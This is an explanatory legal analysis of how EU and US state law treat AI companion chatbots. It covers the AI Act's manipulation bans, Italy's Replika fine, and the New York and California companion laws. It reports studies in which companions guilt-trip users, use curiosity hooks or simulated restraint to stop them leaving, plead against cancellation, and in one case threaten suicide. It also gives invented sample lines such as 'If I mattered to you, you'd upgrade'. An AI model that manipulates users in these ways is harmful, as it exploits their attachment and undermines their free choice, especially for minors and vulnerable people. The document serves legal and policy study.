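# How the law treats manipulation by AI companions in the European Union and the United States

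## What AI companions are and how they can manipulate users

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend, a romantic partner or a confidant. Replika and Character.AI are among the best known. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. It also cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once. Many users find comfort in these products, but lawmakers and regulators in the European Union and the United States worry that an operator, the person or company that makes the chatbot available, can use a user's bond with the chatbot to keep them talking or paying.

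### What counts as a companion chatbot

A companion chatbot, as a working definition, is an AI system that holds human-like conversation and can sustain a relationship with a user over many sessions, though each statute has its own wording. That relationship distinguishes it from a customer service bot. A bank's bot may write friendly, fluent English, but the exchange ends once it has dealt with a lost card. California's law therefore excludes bots that serve only customer service or business purposes (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026).

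General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are harder to classify. Their makers sell them for many tasks, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) counts them as possible companions because many such systems write in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and flatter the user. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. Six of them had relationships with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok, none of which is primarily a dating product.

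### How attachment forms, and who profits from it

Much of a user's attachment to an AI companion comes from its memory. When a chatbot brings up a small detail from last week, the user feels that someone was listening. One former Replika user told Chen and Hiniker that the more her companion kept records and adapted to her, "the more endearing I found her". A persona gives the user a particular character to become attached to, with a name, a face and sometimes a life outside the chat. Replika has a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. Unprompted messages extend the relationship into the rest of the day. While another woman in the study was visiting her real boyfriend, she got a phone notification from her companion that read, "why are you with a person and not me right now?"

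There is experimental evidence that design choices like these produce attachment. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a language model sought a relationship with its users, and followed those users for a month. The relationship-seeking versions made people more attached and sadder when conversations ended. The effect peaked at a moderate setting, so a companion need not be extremely affectionate to create attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of any other technology. They expected to mourn only the loss of a beloved pet more.

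Companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) points out that all of these benefit from longer use. Some apps charge for intimacy. Rauh and colleagues audited five popular companion apps and found that three score the "relationship" in levels, with higher levels unlocking features such as more intimacy. Paradot told a tester that it was creating memories, then showed an upgrade offer when the tester tapped to see them. A user of another app told Chen and Hiniker that her AI boyfriend would quarrel with her and block her, and that winning him back used up her free messages until she had to pay for more.

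That last story is one user's account, and it doesn't establish that anyone at the company planned the quarrels. A language model can learn to act like a jealous boyfriend from fiction, and the operator profits whether or not anyone planned it.

### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and exploitation

Businesses ordinarily try to keep their customers, so the law has to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence when, for example, an AI companion discourages a user from leaving or cancelling.

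Persuasion offers reasons that the person is free to weigh. An AI companion might tell a user, "You practise Spanish with me most days, so the yearly plan would cost you less." There is little to object to if the sums are right. Deception creates a false belief. "If you cancel tonight, they'll delete me" is deceptive when no deletion will follow.

Manipulation uses a bias or an emotional weak point to undermine a person's free choice, and it doesn't require a falsehood. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" may be true, but it keeps people in the conversation because an unfinished story is hard to walk away from. Exploitation of a vulnerability takes advantage of something that makes a particular person easier to sway, such as youth, illness or grief, so it depends on who receives the message. "You said nobody has called since the funeral. Who will you talk to if you cancel?" would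 be cruel to send to a new widower but would only confuse someone who isn't bereaved.

One message can belong to several of these categories. "Please don't leave, I need you" plays on guilt, and it is arguably also deceptive, because there is no good evidence that the software needs anyone. Correcting the false belief may not remove the message's emotional effect. Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that almost all users know they are talking to an AI but still respond socially.

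### What happens when users say goodbye

The most detailed evidence of manipulation concerns the end of a conversation. Many people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. De Freitas and colleagues, a team led from Harvard Business School, found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chat records, and more often in long conversations. A farewell is useful to an operator because it shows that the user is about to leave.

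The team then audited six apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a stock goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two of them classified the replies by hand. They judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps evidently don't need them. The study's main figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to about 31%. The paper's abstract refers to "real farewells", but although the apps' replies were real, no human user was trying to leave.

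To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then send a prewritten goodbye. Each participant was randomly assigned to receive either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Example from the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average stay after the goodbye |
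|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reply | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds |
| Guilt appeal ("emotional neglect" in the study) | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 42 seconds |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 55 seconds |
| Restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13.4% | 63 seconds |
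| Curiosity hook ("fear of missing out") | "I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 98 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3.2% | – |

The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. Every tactic in the experiment produced more engagement than the neutral reply, but even the strongest held people for only about a minute and a half. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported a 14-fold rise in engagement, measured by the number of messages, which rose from an average of 0.23 to 3.6.

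Curiosity explained why people stayed after the "one more thing" hook, and anger explained some of the extra messages, as people wrote back to complain. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Neither did guilt, perhaps because people seldom feel they owe much to a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. The study did not test whether guilt works on someone who has been attached to a chatbot for a year. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three quarters of them the participant said again that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it.

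To study later reactions, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,137 other adults read and rate a short exchange from an imaginary app. The ratings are readers' judgments of a sample, and the researchers did not follow up with the original participants. On a 100-point scale of intention to quit the app, the neutral reply scored 46, the guilt appeal 70 and the arm-grabbing 74. The curiosity hook, which had held the original participants longest, scored 43, no worse than the neutral reply.

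*The Prompt* (2026), from the HBS AI Institute, summarizes research showing that curiosity loses some of its force once users perceive a manipulative intent. *AI Watchdog* (2026), reviewing earlier work, finds that users who spot a manipulative design still report that it influences them. Both could be right if awareness weakens the effect without removing it.

This evidence does not show lasting harm. The experiments measured only the few minutes after a single goodbye, among paid adults who had not used the chatbot before. They did not track sleep, mood or dependence. De Freitas and colleagues leave open the long-term effects, the effects on adolescents, and whether such messages come from developers' instructions or emerge from training.

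In a 2026 study, Rauh and colleagues told five apps that they were going to unsubscribe. Most replied with sadness or asked for a justification, and Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" This agrees with the Harvard audit, though it rests on one message per app. Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships and found a more serious case, in which a companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it. Their 16 participants chose which parts of their chats to share, so the study can't show how common such behavior is. Pleading may not be the usual method. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika with simulated users and classed 40% of the replies as expressing curiosity, which draws the user into saying more. Not every follow-up question is manipulative, however.

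*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants returned. The analysis corrects for dropouts, but the survey can't rule out that people who were already withdrawing from others turned to the chatbot. It also didn't separate the effects of manipulative messages from those of companionship in general. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes the findings in the wider literature as mixed, with effects that depend on users' circumstances and how they use the product.

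### The deaths that prompted legislation

Lawmakers acted before that evidence was settled. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Both families sued. The Raines allege in their complaint that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's 2025 companion chatbot law, cited the Florida death as a reason to act. Within two years, legislators in nearly every state had introduced chatbot safety bills, Karpas reports.

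### A test case in three versions

In an invented example, a user of a companion app says goodnight to the companion, Mira, who replies, "You're leaving me already? I'll just sit here in the dark until you come back."

In version 1, the user is an adult. She stays for ten more minutes and then goes to bed.

In version 2, the user is 15. He gets messages like this every night for months. He loses sleep, starts missing school and falls behind.

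In version 3, the user is a lonely adult who installed the app because it was advertised as a way to relieve depression. After the guilt appeal, Mira presses him to buy a subscription: "If I mattered to you, you'd upgrade."

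## The EU ban on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people

If Mira's operator offers the app in the European Union, the goodnight message could fall under two bans in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in a way that causes significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation to distort behavior in a way that causes such harm. Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025.

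National market surveillance authorities, which work within the EU's product safety system, enforce the bans. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act contains no private right of action, so an injured user who wants compensation has to rely on other liability law.

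The main guide to both bans is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the bans authoritatively. The Commission favors a narrow reading, partly because these bans carry the Act's highest fines.

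### What the ban on manipulation requires

Article 5(1)(a) applies only when a case meets all its conditions. The first is that a company places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. Placing on the market means supplying the system in the EU for the first time, whether paid or free, and cloud access counts. Putting into service means supplying it for first use, including the company's own use. "Use" covers any later stage of the system's life. A Californian company that offers a companion app to people in France must therefore comply. So must the maker of a general-purpose chatbot, whom the European Commission expects to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation before release.

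The system must also deploy a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. A subliminal technique works outside a person's awareness, like an image that flashes by too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit a bias or a psychological weak point, and deceptive ones use false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. The user can read Mira's guilt appeal, so it is not subliminal, but the Act's preamble extends the ban to techniques that people notice and still cannot resist. This matters for companions because some participants in the Harvard farewell experiment recognized the pressure well enough to write back angrily, which kept them in the conversation.

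Next, the technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behavior, which means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision so that they do something they would not otherwise have done. As in EU consumer law, an authority can show that the technique is capable of changing behavior and need not prove that it actually did. The authority normally considers the average member of the group that the system affects, but the European Commission allows it to consider a particular individual when the manipulation is highly personalized. That approach would probably suit a companion that has spent months learning what influences one user.

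The distorted behavior must then cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can fall on the user or on someone else. Whether it is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small harms can also accumulate or combine. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent, encouraging addiction-like behavior and potentially leading to suicidal behavior. The guidelines also describe a companion that falls outside the ban, even though it is human-like and makes users more engaged, because it is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

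Finally, the guidelines call for a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts this as a separate fifth condition, although the Act's wording ("thereby causing") already implies it. Part of the test is whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If a user becomes depressed because of life events the company could not have known about, the depression does not count against the company.

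### Why "purposefully" does not mean that someone intended it

The European Commission reads "purposefully" in the ban as referring to the objective aim of the technique, not the intentions of anyone at the company. The ban can therefore cover a chatbot that learned to manipulate without any human planning it. This may happen because its training data contains a lot of manipulation, or because the people who help to train it give manipulative answers higher ratings.

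The rest of the article supports this reading, since it covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behavior. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to distort behavior, and that lawmakers extended it during the negotiations to systems that have that effect.

Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken appropriate precautions against any reasonably likely significant harm. An operator therefore gains little by showing that nobody wrote Mira's clingy lines, and more by showing that it tested for such lines and tried to remove them. A company could still argue in court that the Commission's reading leaves "purposefully" with very little meaning. If the Commission is right, though, an authority would not have to settle where manipulative farewells come from, a question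 De Freitas and colleagues left open.

### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit one of the listed vulnerabilities, whether or not they use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. It still requires material distortion and significant harm, but it omits the words about impairing an informed decision. The European Commission explains that vulnerable people are already less able to make such decisions and to protect themselves.

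The ban on exploiting vulnerable people covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Age covers everyone under 18, as well as older people whose cognitive capacities have declined. Disability covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. A specific social or economic situation means belonging to a disadvantaged group, such as people in extreme poverty or an ethnic minority, and can include temporary unemployment or heavy debt. According to the guidelines, loneliness does not qualify because anyone may experience it, but exploiting it may still violate Article 5(1)(a).

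Several of the Commission's examples involve products that act like friends to their users. In one, an AI toy keeps a child playing by offering praise and digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. In another, a human-like system simulates emotions and fosters an unhealthy attachment in children, which may leave them anxious, dependent and less able to form ordinary relationships. In a third, a therapeutic chatbot for people with mental disabilities exploits their limitations to sell them expensive medical products. The Commission stresses that it does not object to AI toys, games and assistants in general.

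Some systems could fall under either ban. Under the guidelines, Article 5(1)(a) takes precedence if the manipulation works regardless of a person's particular vulnerability. Article 5(1)(b) applies if the system targets a listed group or aims to exploit that group's weakness.

### Lawful persuasion and precautions

Neither ban is meant to stop companies from persuading people. According to the European Commission, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it requires being open about what the system is doing, giving accurate information and leaving people able to weigh it. Consent can also matter. For example, a language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if it tells its users and they freely agree. By contrast, a system is manipulative if it secretly reads shoppers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

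Precautions can also help a company's case. The guidelines recommend that companies explain clearly what the system can and cannot do, give users controls, comply with other relevant laws, and follow established industry practices for safe design. For a companion, this might mean testing how it responds to goodbyes and letting users switch off unprompted messages. Such measures are evidence that the company tried to prevent foreseeable harm, but they do not guarantee immunity. A safety policy would be weak evidence if the company's own records showed that users were losing sleep.

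### The two bans applied to Mira

In version 1, where an adult stays for ten extra minutes, the operator has supplied an AI system and the guilt appeal is plausibly manipulative. Material distortion is doubtful, since guilt appeals held people only briefly in the Harvard experiment. The case fails regardless, because ten minutes of lost sleep is too brief and reversible to be significant harm. The number of people affected counts toward significance, but the guidelines also require a significant effect on individuals, so an authority could not establish significant harm by adding up ten minutes from each of a million users. Article 5(1)(b) does not apply either, since nothing suggests that the adult has a listed vulnerability.

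Version 2 is the strongest case. The user is 15, so Article 5(1)(b) covers him because of his age. His lost sleep and trouble at school closely match another of the European Commission's examples, an addictive game that makes children lose sleep and do poorly in class. The operator might answer that Mira sends the same message to everyone and does not exploit youth in particular. That argument could move the case to Article 5(1)(a), but the authority would still have to consider the effect on children.

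Harm is difficult to prove in version 2. No single message does much damage, and the harm becomes visible only after months. By then the operator can point to other explanations, such as bullying, exam stress or other things on the boy's phone. The Commission accepts that psychological harm accumulates and is difficult to measure. Research offers limited help, because the year-long survey of Character.AI users did not settle cause and effect. An authority would probably need the operator's records to compare the times of Mira's messages with the boy's hours online and his absences from school. However, the authority need only show that significant harm was reasonably likely, and the guidelines call for particular caution where children are concerned.

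In version 3, the adult's loneliness is not a listed vulnerability. Article 5(1)(b) would apply only if he also had, for example, a long-term depressive illness that amounted to a disability, or serious debts. Wanting relief from depression does not establish either. The case therefore depends mainly on Article 5(1)(a). "If I mattered to you, you'd upgrade" puts emotional pressure on a specific purchase, which makes material distortion easier to argue than in version 1, even if he never pays. Harm is again the weakest part of the case, because the price of one subscription is unlikely to count as significant financial harm. The authority would need evidence of repeated spending he could not afford, or of worsening mental health. The advertisement about depression makes such harm easier to foresee, but it is not a technique the AI system deploys, and consumer law is a better fit for a false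 advertisement.

### Is the threshold too high?

The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold for both bans as high and some of the conditions as highly subjective. The operator of a companion chatbot could therefore use guilt on every user every night without violating Article 5, as long as significant harm was not reasonably likely. Critics can argue that the threshold protects users least from gradual dependence, the most worrying risk of companions, because it is so hard to prove.

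The usual reply is that a lower threshold would catch ordinary persuasion. Advertisers and charities routinely appeal to people's emotions, and few companies would risk a fine of 7% of their turnover if a regulator decided an appeal went too far. Some of the European Commission's examples support this concern. Chatbots that use subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking and fake phishing messages used in security training both fall outside the ban because they are unlikely to cause significant harm.

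Ordinary persuasion has other protections besides the harm requirement. An open and accurate sales pitch is not a manipulative technique, and it does not materially distort anyone's behavior. EU consumer law has also banned misleading and aggressive sales practices for years without requiring significant harm, and companies still advertise. A better defense of the high threshold is that Article 5 carries exceptionally large fines and other laws can deal with less serious cases, but this defense works only if those laws cover AI companions.

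### The 2026 amendments and the duty to disclose

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the two manipulation bans unchanged. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans to Article 5 that take effect on December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, a body within the Commission.

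Article 50 separately requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. Morais Leitão's *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026) describes the article's transparency duties as largely unchanged. The amendments did not delay the chatbot duty, but they gave some companies until December 2, 2026 to comply with another part of Article 50. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that this extension concerns machine-readable marks on AI-generated content from systems already on the market.

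A notice reading "Mira is an AI" would probably satisfy Article 50 in all three versions of the test case. But it would do little to weaken the guilt appeal, since people respond socially to chatbots even when they know they are talking to one. The European Commission treats disclosure as a precaution that reduces the risk of deception, and accepts that a chatbot may still distort people's behavior.

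It is unclear whether any authority has yet used Article 5 against a companion chatbot. Italy has fined the maker of one, but under data protection law.

### Italy's fine on Replika's maker

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, blocked Replika in February 2023 after press reports and its own preliminary checks. It later fined the app's American maker, Luka, €5 million for violating the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) explains the reasoning, and its press release *AI* gives the amount. The findings concern the app as it stood on February 2, 2023, exactly two years before the AI Act's bans took effect.

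The authority found three failures:

- Luka had not identified a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for each way in which it used personal data. Its privacy policy gave no legal basis at all for using data to develop the language model behind Replika.
- The privacy policy was available only in English, did not say how long Luka kept data, and did not make clear that the service was for adults only.
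- Luka had no age checks, although it said that it excluded minors. The app asked for a name, an email address and a gender, and it did not block users who said that they were under 18.

The Garante could make these findings without proving that Replika had manipulated anyone, distorted a particular user's decisions or caused a particular injury. A company violates the GDPR if it uses personal data without identifying a legal basis, even if its chatbot never pressures anyone to stay. The Garante mentioned sexually explicit replies and reported cases of self-harm as evidence of the risk to minors. It could establish most of the violations by reading the privacy policy and examining the sign-up process, which is far easier than reconstructing how a user felt over months of conversation.

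The same approach would help in version 2 of the test case if Mira's operator had no effective age checks. It would help the adults less, because an operator can fix its privacy policy and verify every user's age while its companion still pleads with people not to leave. By the time of the decision, Luka had corrected its description of legal bases and introduced an age check, but the Garante found that a user could register with a false birth date and later enter the real one without losing access. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct the remaining faults.

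Luka has appealed, and the published decision omits some passages while the case is pending. Jurisdiction may be an issue, because Luka told the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge. The Garante found no evidence of one. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's order against OpenAI on jurisdictional grounds, without examining the alleged violations (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026).

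### Other EU law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The GDPR can also apply more directly to manipulation because it requires companies to process personal data fairly. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that European data protection authorities consider manipulative design a violation of this requirement when it leads people into choices that harm their privacy. A companion's plea to share more secrets would fit this description better than a plea to stay up late.

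The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, bans manipulative interfaces only on online platforms, which are services that spread users' content to the public. A private chat with Mira therefore probably falls outside the ban. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against unfair selling, is more likely to apply. It covers misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to affect a consumer's decision to buy, so it is well suited to both the advertisement and the sales pressure in version 3.

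On November 11, 2026 the Commission proposed to replace that directive with a Digital Fairness Act. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that the proposal would ban businesses from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The ban would extend beyond online platforms, and its wording does not require significant harm. The proposal also rewords the test for vulnerable consumers to include "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair their judgment. That might cover some lonely or grieving users whom Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act leaves out. It is less certain that a message a chatbot composes during a conversation would count as part of the interface's design or operation. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

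Writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still relies too much on users to avoid manipulation. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome much of the proposal but question its scope and coherence.

In September 2026, the Commission proposed a separate law for minors, the EU KIDS Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said it would stop chatbots from acting as "human friends" to underage users, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Such a rule would address version 2 without a dispute over how much harm Mira had caused.

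Neither proposal is law. When the Commission published the Digital Fairness Act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had not yet taken positions on it. Its rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force, so Mira's operator would not have to follow them before late 2027.

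## State laws on companion chatbots in New York and California

New York and California have each passed two laws on companion chatbots. The first law in each state is in force and mainly requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a crisis protocol for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Neither of these laws bans manipulation as such. The second law in each state takes effect in 2027 and restricts manipulation directly, but it protects only users under 18.

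| | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 | New York, S9051B | California, SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In force since November 5, 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; most duties start July 1, 2027 |
| Protects | All users | All users; extra rules for known minors until the end of 2026 | Minors | Minors |
| AI disclosure | Daily, and every three hours in long chats | If a reasonable person would be misled | Chatbot may not pose as human | Repeated notices suited to children |
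| Crisis protocol | Yes | Yes | None, but bans output that promotes self-harm | Yes, with extra steps in an emergency |
| Manipulative design | No rule | No rule | 12 banned features | Reasonable measures against 14 behaviors |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Injured users | Attorney general | Public prosecutors and harmed children |

### Which chatbots the laws cover

Article 47 of New York's General Business Law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three, because the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) joins them with "and". California's SB 243 depends more on what a chatbot can do. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers AI systems that give adaptive,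 human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions.

The two laws may treat a general assistant such as ChatGPT differently. New York excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help, so the maker of a general assistant has a good argument that Article 47 does not apply. California excludes a productivity bot only if people use it for nothing else. Trade groups led by TechNet objected to including general assistants, which they considered less likely to be mistaken for humans. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) replied that the bill was about harmful attachment, not about people mistaking chatbots for humans.

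California's SB 243 exempts a video game character, such as a blacksmith, if it can talk only about the game, but not if it will also discuss the player's divorce. New York's Article 47 has no exemption for games, but a blacksmith that only sells swords does not meet its definition of an AI companion. Both laws exclude bots used only for customer service.

SB 1119 keeps SB 243's definition, while New York's S9051B uses a much broader one. The New York definition covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation and provides "ongoing, adaptive responses", according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). That includes general assistants and any game character that runs on generative AI. A bank's customer service bot is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics, such as a customer's breakup.

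### What the laws in force require

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires New York operators to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, but need not do so more than once a day, and must repeat it at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer those users to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline.

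The state attorney general enforces Article 47 and can seek up to $15,000 per day. The money goes to a suicide prevention fund under the New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement* (2025). Attorney General Letitia James has said she will not hesitate to act against unsafe AI products, the radio station WSHU (2025) reported.

Article 47 is easily confused with A6767, an earlier bill that would have created an article with the same number. That bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have required a notice that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", extended the crisis protocol to threats against other people, and given some injured people a private right of action, the right to sue without waiting for a public authority. Article 47, which legislators passed as part of the state budget, contains none of these provisions.

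California's SB 243 requires an AI notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human, so an app that clearly labels Mira as an AI may never have to send one. Operators must publish details of their crisis protocol and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging the user to engage in sexual conduct.

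### What legislators cut from SB 243

An earlier version of SB 243 would have restricted manipulation by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use it more. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), pediatricians supported this clause because such rewards can lead to compulsive use. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee thought the clause would cover unsolicited messages such as "I miss you". It would probably have covered Mira's goodnight message too, whatever the user's age.

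The clause was still in the bill on August 20, 2025, according to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 243* (2025), but it is not in the enacted law. Legislators also removed a requirement for regular independent audits and narrowed the AI notice, which every user would originally have seen at the start of each interaction. They added the rules for known minors. The cuts came after trade groups complained about cost and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected on free speech grounds, though these objections may not have caused the cuts.

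From July 1, 2027, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols. An earlier version of the bill would have required them to report how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject first. That last figure would have been better evidence of the chatbot's behavior than the number of referrals, which could be high because many users are in distress or because the operator is good at detecting it.

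### Suing under SB 243

Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal costs, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An injury in fact is a concrete harm, such as self-harm or a worsened mental illness. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) explains that a missing notice is not enough by itself. This partly answers TechNet's complaint that a glitch in the three-hour notice could expose a company to lawsuits.

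SB 243 does not specify how to count violations. Suppose an operator knows that a user is 15 but fails to send him 20 required break reminders, and the lost sleep leads to $6,000 in medical bills. If a court counts each missed reminder as a violation, the statutory amount is 20 × $1,000 = $20,000, and the user recovers that because it exceeds his losses. If the court counts the whole failure as one violation, the statutory amount is only $1,000, and he recovers his $6,000. Under either method, he must show that the missing reminders caused his injury, which is difficult if he would have ignored them.

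It is unclear whether anyone has yet sued under SB 243, or whether New York has penalized an operator under Article 47.

### Adam's Law in California

California's second companion chatbot law, SB 1119, followed a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025. That bill, AB 1064, would have kept minors away from companions foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior. OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, but dropped it after other child safety groups objected. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes SB 1119 as building on that measure. Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026.

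The law requires age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a minor. An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Apps rely mostly on the phone's operating system, which collects the user's age at setup and sends the app an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that websites will probably have to follow regulations that the state attorney general proposed in May. These would allow facial age estimation and identity documents, but would not let an operator rely on a user's word alone. An operator that excludes minors must still check ages and publish how it does so, but avoids most of the other duties.

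An operator that admits minors must use protective default settings that only a parent can change. By default, the companion has no lasting memory of past conversations and sends no push notifications. A session ends after one hour, and a child can chat for no more than two hours a day. The app may store conversations for users aged 16 and 17 to reopen, as long as it does not use them to build a profile. These defaults remove some of the features that produce attachment, without anyone having to judge whether a particular message was manipulative.

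The law also lists 14 kinds of chatbot behavior that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent with children. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the list, which includes:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently;
- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion;
- asking for purchases as if the relationship depended on them;
- simulating romantic interest, or encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support;
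- flattering the child excessively, or telling the child to hide how much they use the app.

The duty is to take reasonable measures, so a single clingy message does not prove a violation. A separate ban covers dark patterns, which are designs that substantially impair a user's choices. It applies only to the safety features and controls that the law requires, not to the conversation itself.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, an operator must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent audits start later. An existing operator must have its first by January 1, 2029, and another every two years after that. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The statute contains two versions of the audit section with the same schedule, and another bill, AB 1405, determines which one applies.

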